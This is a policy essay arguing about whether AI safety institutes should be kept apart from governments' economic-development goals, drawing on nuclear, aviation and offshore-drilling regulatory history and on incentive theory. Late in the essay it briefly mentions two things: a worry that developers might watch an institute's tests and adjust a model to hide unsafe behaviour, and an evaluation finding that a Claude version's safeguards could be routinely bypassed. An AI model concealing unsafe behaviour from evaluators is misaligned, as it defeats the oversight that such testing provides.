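In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three of its reactors melted down. A parliamentary inquiry called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. It found that NISA, the nuclear regulator, had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut all power to the plant, but had not made TEPCO fix the problem.

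In September 2012, the government replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry.

### A treaty that requires separation

Diplomats had agreed on a rule against this kind of conflict long before Fukushima. They adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in Vienna on 17 June 1994, according to the Centre for International Law's *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994). Article 8(2) requires each country to take appropriate steps to ensure "an effective separation" between the functions of its nuclear regulator and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy (full text in Euratom's *Convention on nuclear safety*, 1999).

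The article does not define "effective" or require a separate ministry. Japan had joined the convention in the 1990s and still put its regulator inside the industry ministry. Article 8(1) also requires countries to give the regulator enough authority, competence, money and staff. A separate regulator with no engineers would not meet that requirement or serve the treaty's purpose.

### Do agencies with two jobs perform worse?

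Inquiry reports usually follow disasters, so they leave out agencies that combine two jobs without trouble. Carrigan therefore compared 144 American federal agencies, using scores from the White House budget office. Between 2002 and 2008, its examiners graded more than 1,000 government programmes, partly on whether they had achieved their goals. Carrigan averaged these results for each agency on a scale from 0 to 100.

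| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and has another major job | 38 | 47.9 |

The 38 agencies with both kinds of work scored nine points lower on average than the other 106. A gap this large would arise less than 2 per cent of the time if there were no real difference. The gap stayed about the same after Carrigan adjusted for the agencies' funding and political leanings.

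This supports the critics of dual mandates, but another of Carrigan's results does not. These agencies' regulatory programmes scored about the same as their other programmes, averaging 49.0 and 48.2. If the agencies had neglected regulation in favour of their other work, the regulatory programmes should have scored worse. Agencies that spent a larger share of their money on regulation did no better or worse overall. Agencies that combined the jobs seem to have performed poorly at both.

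The scores are a limited measure of safety because they show whether programmes met their goals, and an agency can meet its goals for years before an accident reveals that they were the wrong ones. The examiners worked for President George W. Bush, and agencies with a conservative reputation received noticeably higher scores. Many of the 38 agencies combined regulation with work other than promoting the industry, such as research or giving out grants.

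The comparison also cannot show what would happen if a government split one of these agencies. Politicians may give two jobs to one agency when the jobs are difficult and closely connected, and such jobs might go badly even in separate agencies.

Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), is more relevant to agencies that promote an industry. It also covers a broad set of federal agencies and finds that those with more programmes perform worse, largely because they are more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or companies. For example, an agency might have to both help and police oil companies.

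### The case for keeping two jobs together

Despite the low scores, Carrigan argues that combining regulation with other work in one agency can be better than separating them. Two jobs with conflicting goals may still depend on the same information, which separate agencies may fail to share.

His example from finance is the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which sets interest rates and also supervises banks. After the financial crisis of 2008, critics said monetary policy had distracted it from supervision. Its defenders replied that supervising banks gave it information it needed to set interest rates and to decide when to lend in an emergency. Congress left supervision with the Federal Reserve but created a senior post to oversee that work. It moved consumer protection to a new bureau, which was formally part of the Federal Reserve but had its own head.

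Carrigan also disputes the usual account of the Minerals Management Service. The agency had already separated its revenue collectors from its drilling regulators. Many of the collectors worked in Colorado, while the regulators for the Gulf of Mexico were in Louisiana. This should have limited the influence of revenue goals on safety decisions, though it may also have made it harder for the two groups to work together.

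He thinks politics explains much of the agency's leniency. Politicians and much of the public wanted more offshore oil, and the agency's priorities reflected that. A separate safety bureau would have faced the same pressure and might have written similar rules.

This argument weakens the claim that Salazar's reorganisation removed the main cause of the disaster, but it does not fully clear the MMS. Leasing and safety were closer to each other than either was to revenue collection, and the distance between Colorado and Louisiana did not separate them.

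### Did separation make these industries safer?

In each case, other things changed at about the same time as the mandate.

| Agency | Change to its mandate | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| AEC | Split in January 1975 | Court defeat, new chairman and more money for regulation before the split; new rules after Three Mile Island |
| FAA | Duty to promote aviation reduced in 1996 | More independence from the transport department; a safety commission; fire protection in cargo holds required from 1998 |
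| MMS | Split in 2010 and 2011 | New rules on well design and safety management in 2010 |
| NISA | Replaced in 2012 | Reactors shut down after the accident; stricter standards in 2013 |

The American nuclear industry had the longest time to show an effect. The NRC was two months old when a technician using a candle to look for air leaks started a seven-hour fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Four years later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators misread the signs and reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half of the reactor core melted. Similar faults had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together.

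The NRC, an independent regulator, had missed this danger much as its predecessor had. Both had concentrated on breaks in large pipes and paid little attention to small faults and human error. The NRC then changed its training rules, set up an office to study faults across the industry, and placed at least two inspectors at each site. These measures addressed the causes of the accident much more directly than the split had.

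The split brought in less new money than first appears. The Senate committee expected the new regulator to have an operating budget of $125.4 million in 1975, compared with $54.4 million for the AEC's regulators the year before. But about $53 million of the new budget seems to have been for safety research, which the AEC had managed on its development side. The remaining $72.4 million was only $4.4 million more than the AEC had already planned for regulation in 1975. The Senate Committee on Government Operations expected the whole reorganisation to cost only about $4 million a year more.

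The new regulator was to have 1,923 staff, up from 1,400. But the AEC had already planned to increase the number to 1,745, so about two-thirds of the 523 extra posts would also have come without the split.

The split did give regulators more control. Walker writes that the NRC had the final word on safety, so officials responsible for developing nuclear power could no longer easily overrule it. The original bill would have left the NRC to rely on the development agency and outside contractors for research, but the Senate committee insisted that it have its own research staff. If another set of tests went badly, the officials who received the results would have no breeder programme to protect. This is the best argument for separation in the four cases, because it addresses something that officials are known to have done.

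The FAA is harder to judge. The 1998 rule on cargo holds addressed the kind of fire that brought down the ValuJet aircraft. The FAA could have introduced it under its old mandate, and after 110 deaths it would have been under great pressure to do so. After a review prompted by recent accidents, the U.S. Congress also recognised that the FAA needed more staff.

It is hard to judge Japan's new nuclear authority by the first years after Fukushima, because a shutdown reactor is less likely to melt down whoever regulates it. The authority's independence may have made it easier to keep reactors closed until they met the new standards, but a frightened public also wanted them closed.

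A quiet period after a reform is weak evidence that the reform worked, because disasters are rare. Suppose an industry has a disaster once every 30 years on average. Even if a reform does nothing, there is about a 71 per cent chance that the next ten years will pass without one. Politicians usually reform an agency just after a disaster, so their reforms will often seem to have worked.

Researchers could learn more from smaller events, such as near misses and serious faults found by inspectors, and from how long companies take to repair the faults. They would need to compare how these figures changed after an agency was split with how they changed over the same period in a similar industry whose regulator kept both jobs. None of the four histories includes such a comparison.

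### How much does this apply to AI safety institutes?

The AEC, FAA, MMS and NISA all issued licences or permits, wrote or enforced rules, and could stop a company from operating. Companies therefore had a strong reason to seek lenient treatment, and an agency that wanted the industry to grow had a reason to give it.

Most AI safety institutes only test and advise. The British institute does not approve models, so it cannot be too lenient in approving an unsafe one. The EU's AI Office is the closest parallel to the old agencies because it has legal powers.

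Yet the AEC did not need its licensing powers to hide the Idaho test results. It had funded the research and kept quiet about the unwelcome results to protect a technology it was promoting. An AI institute with a duty to help industry could do the same, and might damage its own work more than the AEC did. An institute produces little besides findings and advice, whereas the AEC could still inspect reactors after it had lost the public's trust.

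The American AI centre is most exposed to this problem because it must defend American companies against foreign regulation. But there is no public evidence that it stopped publishing its research in order to protect them.

Separating safety from promotion would not remove every reason for an agency to stay silent. The 1996 aviation law also barred the FAA from disclosing safety information that companies had volunteered, if disclosure would discourage them from volunteering more. An AI institute that relies on voluntary access to models has a similar reason to be tactful, because frontier developers can refuse to send it their next model. This is true even if the institute has no economic duties and belongs to a ministry with no interest in AI companies. An airline, by contrast, could not refuse an FAA inspection and keep flying.

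## Why treat AI safety and economic development as separate aims?

People who want to separate AI safety from economic development can mean three different things.

The mildest proposal is to justify the two aims separately. A government would justify its safety institute by the dangers the institute helps find and reduce, and its support for AI companies by the growth they bring. Ministers could still mention that the institute might attract a company, but they would fund it even if it attracted none.

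If AI safety and economic development each had their own budget and measure of success, a year without new investment would count against the officials who recruit companies, not against the institute's testers.

The most demanding proposal is separate bodies. Different organisations pursue the two aims, perhaps under different ministers, as in American nuclear power after 1974.

A government can justify AI safety and economic development separately without assigning them to separate bodies. Australia's National AI Plan lists the country's AI safety institute under keeping people safe, yet the industry department runs it. Britain put the two aims in different departments in July 2026, but three months later the Treasury justified new security spending partly as a way to attract investors. Separate justifications support separate bodies only if officials who share an organisation will neglect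 or distort safety work in ways that separate budgets and measures cannot prevent.

### Two targets need two tools

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen showed that a government generally needs as many tools as it has policy targets to reach them all at once. With one tool and two targets, ministers can hit one target and have to accept whatever happens to the other.

Suppose a government wants its institute to test 30 models a year and also wants 500 new jobs at AI companies. Each £2 million of the institute's budget pays for tests of one model and, as a side effect, attracts two jobs. A budget of £60 million pays for the 30 tests but attracts only 60 jobs. To get 500 jobs from the institute alone, the government would have to spend £500 million and test 250 models. If it also had a recruitment scheme that attracted ten jobs for each £1 million, it could reach both targets for £104 million,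 with £60 million going to the institute and £44 million to the scheme.

The rule applies to fixed targets, whereas a government that just wants more safety and more jobs can get some of each from one tool. To help meet fixed targets for both, the second tool must produce tests and jobs in a different proportion from the institute. One ministry could run both the institute and the recruitment scheme, so the rule is a reason for separate budgets but not for separate bodies.

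### What staff do when only one result is visible

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. One example is a school that pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

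In a simple version of their model, a worker has two tasks, and pay is

pay = fixed wage + a × (measured result of task 1) + b × (measured result of task 2)

If an hour of effort is equally tiring on either task and improves either result by the same amount, the worker will spend time on both only if the pay rates a and b are equal. If nobody can measure the result of the second task, b is zero, and any positive a draws effort away from that task. The employer may then do best to pay a fixed wage, even though the first result is easy to measure.

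Civil servants seldom earn commission, but a director whose budget or next job depends on attracting investment has a similar incentive. Ministers who want an institute to both attract investment and prevent harm can count the investment that companies announce, but not the attacks that the institute prevented.

Suppose that 100 testers would reduce the yearly chance of a £10 billion attack from 2 to 1.4 per cent. Each tester then prevents £600,000 of expected harm a year. An institute's director has 80 people testing models and 20 courting investors, each of whom brings in £10 million of announced investment a year. If the director moves 20 testers to courting investors, announced investment doubles from £200 million to £400 million a year, but the yearly chance of an attack rises from 1.52 to 1.64 per cent.

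Ministers would see the extra £200 million immediately but would almost certainly not notice the extra risk, because the director's chance of getting through a five-year term without an attack falls only from 92.6 to 92.1 per cent. Yet the country loses £12 million a year in expected harm. £200 million of investment comes with about 106 jobs, at the rate DSIT reports for its AI Growth Zones. If a tenth of those jobs are additional, and each of these pays £100,000 a year and lasts ten years, the treasury would collect less than £5 million in total from each year's announcements.

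In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the remedy is for the employer to make one person responsible for each task, put the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another, and reward results more strongly in the measurable job. For AI, this means a government should judge its investment office, but never its AI safety institute, by how much investment comes in. The two could still be teams in the same ministry.

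The argument for separate aims assumes that safety work and economic development compete for staff time. If the tests that prevented the most harm also attracted the most companies, rewarding an institute for attracting investment would encourage it to run those tests.

### Which job did the institute fail at?

Officials have a reason to work hard even without bonuses, because good results help them win promotion or a better job elsewhere. *The economics of career concerns, part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) shows that this incentive weakens when an agency has several missions, and weakens further when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders do not know which one the agency is pursuing.

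Suppose an institute publishes two reports in a year and helps bring one company to the country. If its only job is testing, MPs can ask why it published so little. If it also has to attract business, the director can reply that staff spent the year on the company. MPs cannot easily tell whether this is true, so the director's reputation depends less on how well the institute performed.

*Socially Responsible Agencies* (Tirole, 2023) applies this reasoning to central banks that take on climate change and competition authorities that take on social goals. An agency with several missions should ideally have a measure for each and a stated weight for each measure. A minister who wants an institute to promote both safety and growth would have to decide, for example, how many new jobs would make up for one untested model. Governments rarely set such weights. *The Internal Organization of Government*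 (Tirole, 1994) lists unclear weights and unmeasurable goals among the special difficulties of the public sector.

These results are mostly theoretical. Tirole's main practical example is that independent central banks have controlled inflation better than politically controlled ones, but the independent banks gained independence as well as a narrower mission. Carrigan's comparison of American agencies also fits the theory, since agencies that combined regulation with other work scored worse at both.

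A narrow mission does not guarantee accountability, however. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the director of Britain's institute, Byrne (2026) complained that MPs seeking evidence for an inquiry into AI, business and work had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for an answer. The institute then proposed a date when Parliament was not sitting.

### When the revenue fails to appear

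If ministers justify a safety institute by the tax revenue it brings in, it becomes hard to defend when that revenue falls short. On the earlier estimates, the British institute might account for between £16 million and £29 million a year in tax from new jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI, while it costs £60 million. If ministers had promised that it would pay for itself, a Treasury review could correctly find that it had not and recommend closing it, even if its warnings had prevented far more than £60 million of harm.

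Justifying a safety institute on economic grounds also invites comparison with bodies that governments design for growth. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called Britain's 2025 renaming of its institute a missed opportunity. She wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would become a global centre for good practice in using AI. She argued that it would do more for progress in AI than the existing institute's work on a narrow set of risks.

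If the aim is faster adoption, Bhatti is probably right, because experts in using AI can help a hospital introduce it more directly than experts in biological weapons can. But her proposal would replace the safety work, and it would persuade only someone who thinks that work is worth little. A minister who had defended the institute mainly by its effect on adoption would struggle to answer her.

So far, institutes have survived when ministers lost interest in safety, as they did in Canada and the United States.

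### Would a government hold back a finding?

Suppose ministers are negotiating with a developer over a large new office when the institute finds that the developer's latest model has weak safeguards. A minister responsible for both the negotiations and the institute could ask the institute to wait to publish until the company has signed, or to describe the weakness less bluntly. The institute could comply without lying, because testers often have to make uncertain judgements about how serious a weakness is and when it is safe to publish.

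The British government has an incentive of this kind, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Ministers hoped the AI industry would help a weak economy, so the government had reason not to antagonise the heads of AI companies, who could expand their business in Britain or withdraw it. The institute often kept its results private and did not disclose whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Both can be good reasons for secrecy, but secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to notice if officials are protecting a company.

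TIME also reports that in 2023 British officials asked developers for their models' weights, the numbers that make up the underlying neural network. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. Officials dropped the request once it was clear they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and decided it was far more important to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them. They were worried about losing access to models, though, and TIME does not link their decision to any investment.

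There is no well-known case of a government softening or delaying an institute's finding to please a company it was courting. The public evidence points slightly the other way. In November 2024, the American institute published an evaluation in which British and American testers found that people could "routinely" get around the safeguards in a version of Claude. The British government signed its memorandum with Anthropic three months later. In April 2026, while Britain was courting the company, the British institute took only six days to release its findings on Mythos, as The Star reported.

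The Mythos case is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic had itself announced that the model was dangerous and so had little reason to object when testers agreed. The conflict of interest is real, but nobody has shown that it has changed a finding, although a successful cover-up would leave no public trace.

Even a suspected conflict of interest could damage the credibility of a safety institute's evaluations. The AI Security Institute writes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that outside evaluations often gain legitimacy from their "independence and absence of conflicts of interest". To guard against personal conflicts, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps a register that lists the business interests Ian Hogarth and his wife had while he chaired the institute. But no such register covers the government's own interest in winning investment.

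When the British institute was renamed, Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, called for stricter protection, with independent evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". Khlaaf was mainly discussing military uses of AI, and warned that superficial checks could make unsafe systems appear safe. The same principle would rule out testing by an organisation that also makes investment deals with developers. It cannot sensibly rule out all cooperation, because an institute without legal powers needs developers to supply their models.

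Separate measures and budgets would do little about this conflict, since the same minister would still want to secure the new office and avoid controversy in the week before the announcement. The conflict is therefore the strongest argument for separate bodies. But it would remain even with separate bodies if the prime minister, who is responsible for every ministry, wanted the investment badly enough.

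### Are there cheaper ways to attract companies?

Tirole points out that some tools reach a given target more cheaply than others. A government that wants jobs at AI companies can offer visas, computing capacity or tax relief. It can aim these at what the companies need, whereas a safety institute attracts companies only as a side effect.

On the earlier estimates, if the British institute accounts for a tenth of the 940 or so extra places at Anthropic and OpenAI in London, it costs roughly £640,000 a year for each additional job. A subsidy of £20,000 a year for every new job would cost £200,000 a year for each additional one if a tenth of the subsidised jobs were additional. The subsidy would be cheaper than the institute unless that share fell below about 3 per cent. But even with a tenth of the jobs additional, the subsidy would lose money for the treasury, so the comparison only shows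 that the institute is an even more expensive way to create jobs.

Among the other tools, faster visas cost the government little and would help bring in the talent that both companies gave as a reason for expanding in London. Britain's plan to expand public computing costs £2 billion, although scientists will also use the machines. General tax relief pays companies for jobs they would have created anyway.

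This calculation attributes the institute's whole cost to the jobs it attracts and assigns no value to its tests. That would be an absurd way to judge the institute, but advocates invite it when they use those jobs to defend the budget.

### Can a growth argument win money for safety?

Some supporters of AI safety institutes accept that the economic case for them is weak but think it is useful, because ministers who would never pay for safety might pay for growth. The institutes could then do much the same testing.

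The American institute is the best example. In January 2025, TIME reported that its future was uncertain because many Republicans were hostile to government bodies that seemed to obstruct growth. Two months later, Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) defended the institute in terms that the new administration might accept. It warned that releasing untrustworthy models without adequate tests would "scare away" customers, and asked Congress to make the institute permanent and fund it properly.

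That June the administration kept the institute and gave it a duty to help the industry. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the institute's staff test their models, and Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated their existing agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). This gave the administration, which wanted fast innovation, more testing agreements than its predecessor had.

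But officials announced the new agreements because they were becoming more worried about the security risks of powerful models. According to reports the day before the announcement, the White House was also considering clearing new models before release, which gave developers another reason to cooperate. The growth argument may have helped the institute survive in 2025, but fear of AI seems to explain the 2026 agreements better. The centre's budget also remained small.

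In Britain, too, funding has mostly come alongside warnings about AI's dangers. In May 2023, Rishi Sunak asked the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic why they had signed a statement comparing the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. By the end of the year, his government had an institute with £100 million in funding. The extra £120 million in October 2026 was for security. In Australia, where ministers argued for an institute much more on the grounds of trust and adoption, it got A$30 million over four years.

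Three countries are too few to settle the question, and British ministers also used the growth argument. In a February 2025 announcement, relayed in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, they promised that the institute would raise confidence in AI and so put "more money in people's pockets". It is unclear whether this promise helped the institute in that year's spending review.

This objection to justifying the two aims separately gives ministers a tactical reason to mix them, but it does not make the economic claim true. A finance ministry that funded an institute for the sake of growth may also want its money back if the growth doesn't appear. A supporter of safety might still accept that risk if the alternative is no institute. Otherwise, ministers can mention possible economic benefits without making the budget depend on them.

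### What if testing helps business anyway?

A more ambitious reply is that the two aims support each other. Charlton holds this view in Australia, and Brookings offers an example. Since 2017, America's National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested facial recognition software that developers submit voluntarily. It ranks the products by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and races. Buyers can compare brands, and a company with a good product can cite an official result.

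Brookings does not estimate how much this has increased sales, but the rankings plausibly help the market work. That does not show that a government needs to mix the aims. If good tests win customers for AI companies, an institute that concentrates on good tests will do so without an economic target. Brookings proposes an agency dedicated to evaluating models and their safeguards, which fits well with judging the agency by safety alone.

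The reply is stronger when helping business requires work that an institute would not otherwise do. For example, ranking software to help a police force choose is different from secretly testing whether a model can help to build a weapon. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to help set requirements for private testers, which would take time from its own tests. They do warn the institute not to overstretch its technical staff by becoming a research funder or leading the public sector's adoption of AI.

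When an agency receives a new task without enough new money, its leaders are likely to take people from the old one, especially if the new task matters to politicians who can help the leaders' careers. Tirole calls this "mission substitution". Separate funding is a good remedy. If ministers want the institute to help private testers, they can pay for ten extra engineers and judge that work separately. The reply is therefore compatible with measuring and funding the two aims separately, and adds a reason to do so.

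The case for separate bodies is weaker because few people know how to test frontier models, and a second organisation would have to compete with the institute for them. Some of the work could still be divided. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, for example, would leave certification to the national accreditation service.

In the same plan, Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want the institute to act as an honest broker between countries, since neither of the AI superpowers created it. But foreign developers may be less inclined to see it that way if it is also supposed to help British testing firms win contracts.

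### What a separate institute might lose

Testers need some ties to the industry. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix weaknesses in their systems. The institute also recruits some researchers from the companies whose models it tests.

Good relations with developers have produced useful concessions. Some researchers worried that companies might watch the institute's tests and adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour. According to TIME, the developers agreed not to keep logs of the tests on their servers or make individual testers identify themselves. A hostile institute with no legal powers would have struggled to get those terms.

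None of this required the testers to share a ministry with officials who seek investment. The British institute has worked with the same developers both while in the science department and while in the Cabinet Office. It lost early access to new models two months after the move, but this was because of a request from Washington. According to Kelly, a senior American official called holding back models "our policy with every new frontier model". The need for access is therefore a poor argument against giving testers a different minister, though it is a good argument against cutting them off from companies.

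Influence is a bigger problem for separate bodies. An institute inside an industry ministry can warn officials before they approve a subsidy or a data centre. An outside body may hear about the decision only afterwards. If it has 30 staff and the ministry has thousands, it may also lose most arguments that reach the prime minister.

Giving the two aims to separate agencies can improve decisions if someone can settle their disputes. In another 1999 paper, Dewatripont and Tirole proposed that governments may do better with agencies that each argue for one aim than with one agency that weighs them all, because each then has a reason to look hard for evidence on its own side. Tirole accepts that a single agency can resolve conflicts more easily, and that competing agencies need a referee such as the prime minister.

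Britain's arrangement suits this model fairly well because the Cabinet Office is close to the referee. In Australia, an institute that left the industry department might end up with no senior minister who had much reason to read its findings. Small advisory institutes should therefore not be made separate bodies as a general rule, because they could lose influence. Their governments can deal with much of the conflict of interest more simply by letting the institute's director decide when to publish and allowing ministers to intervene only for national security reasons.

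The objection is weaker for a body that can fine companies or keep a product off the market. Such a body can act on its findings without first persuading a minister, and companies have much more to gain if it is lenient. The EU's AI Office now has such powers, but the same director is still responsible for both enforcing the rules and helping the industry grow.
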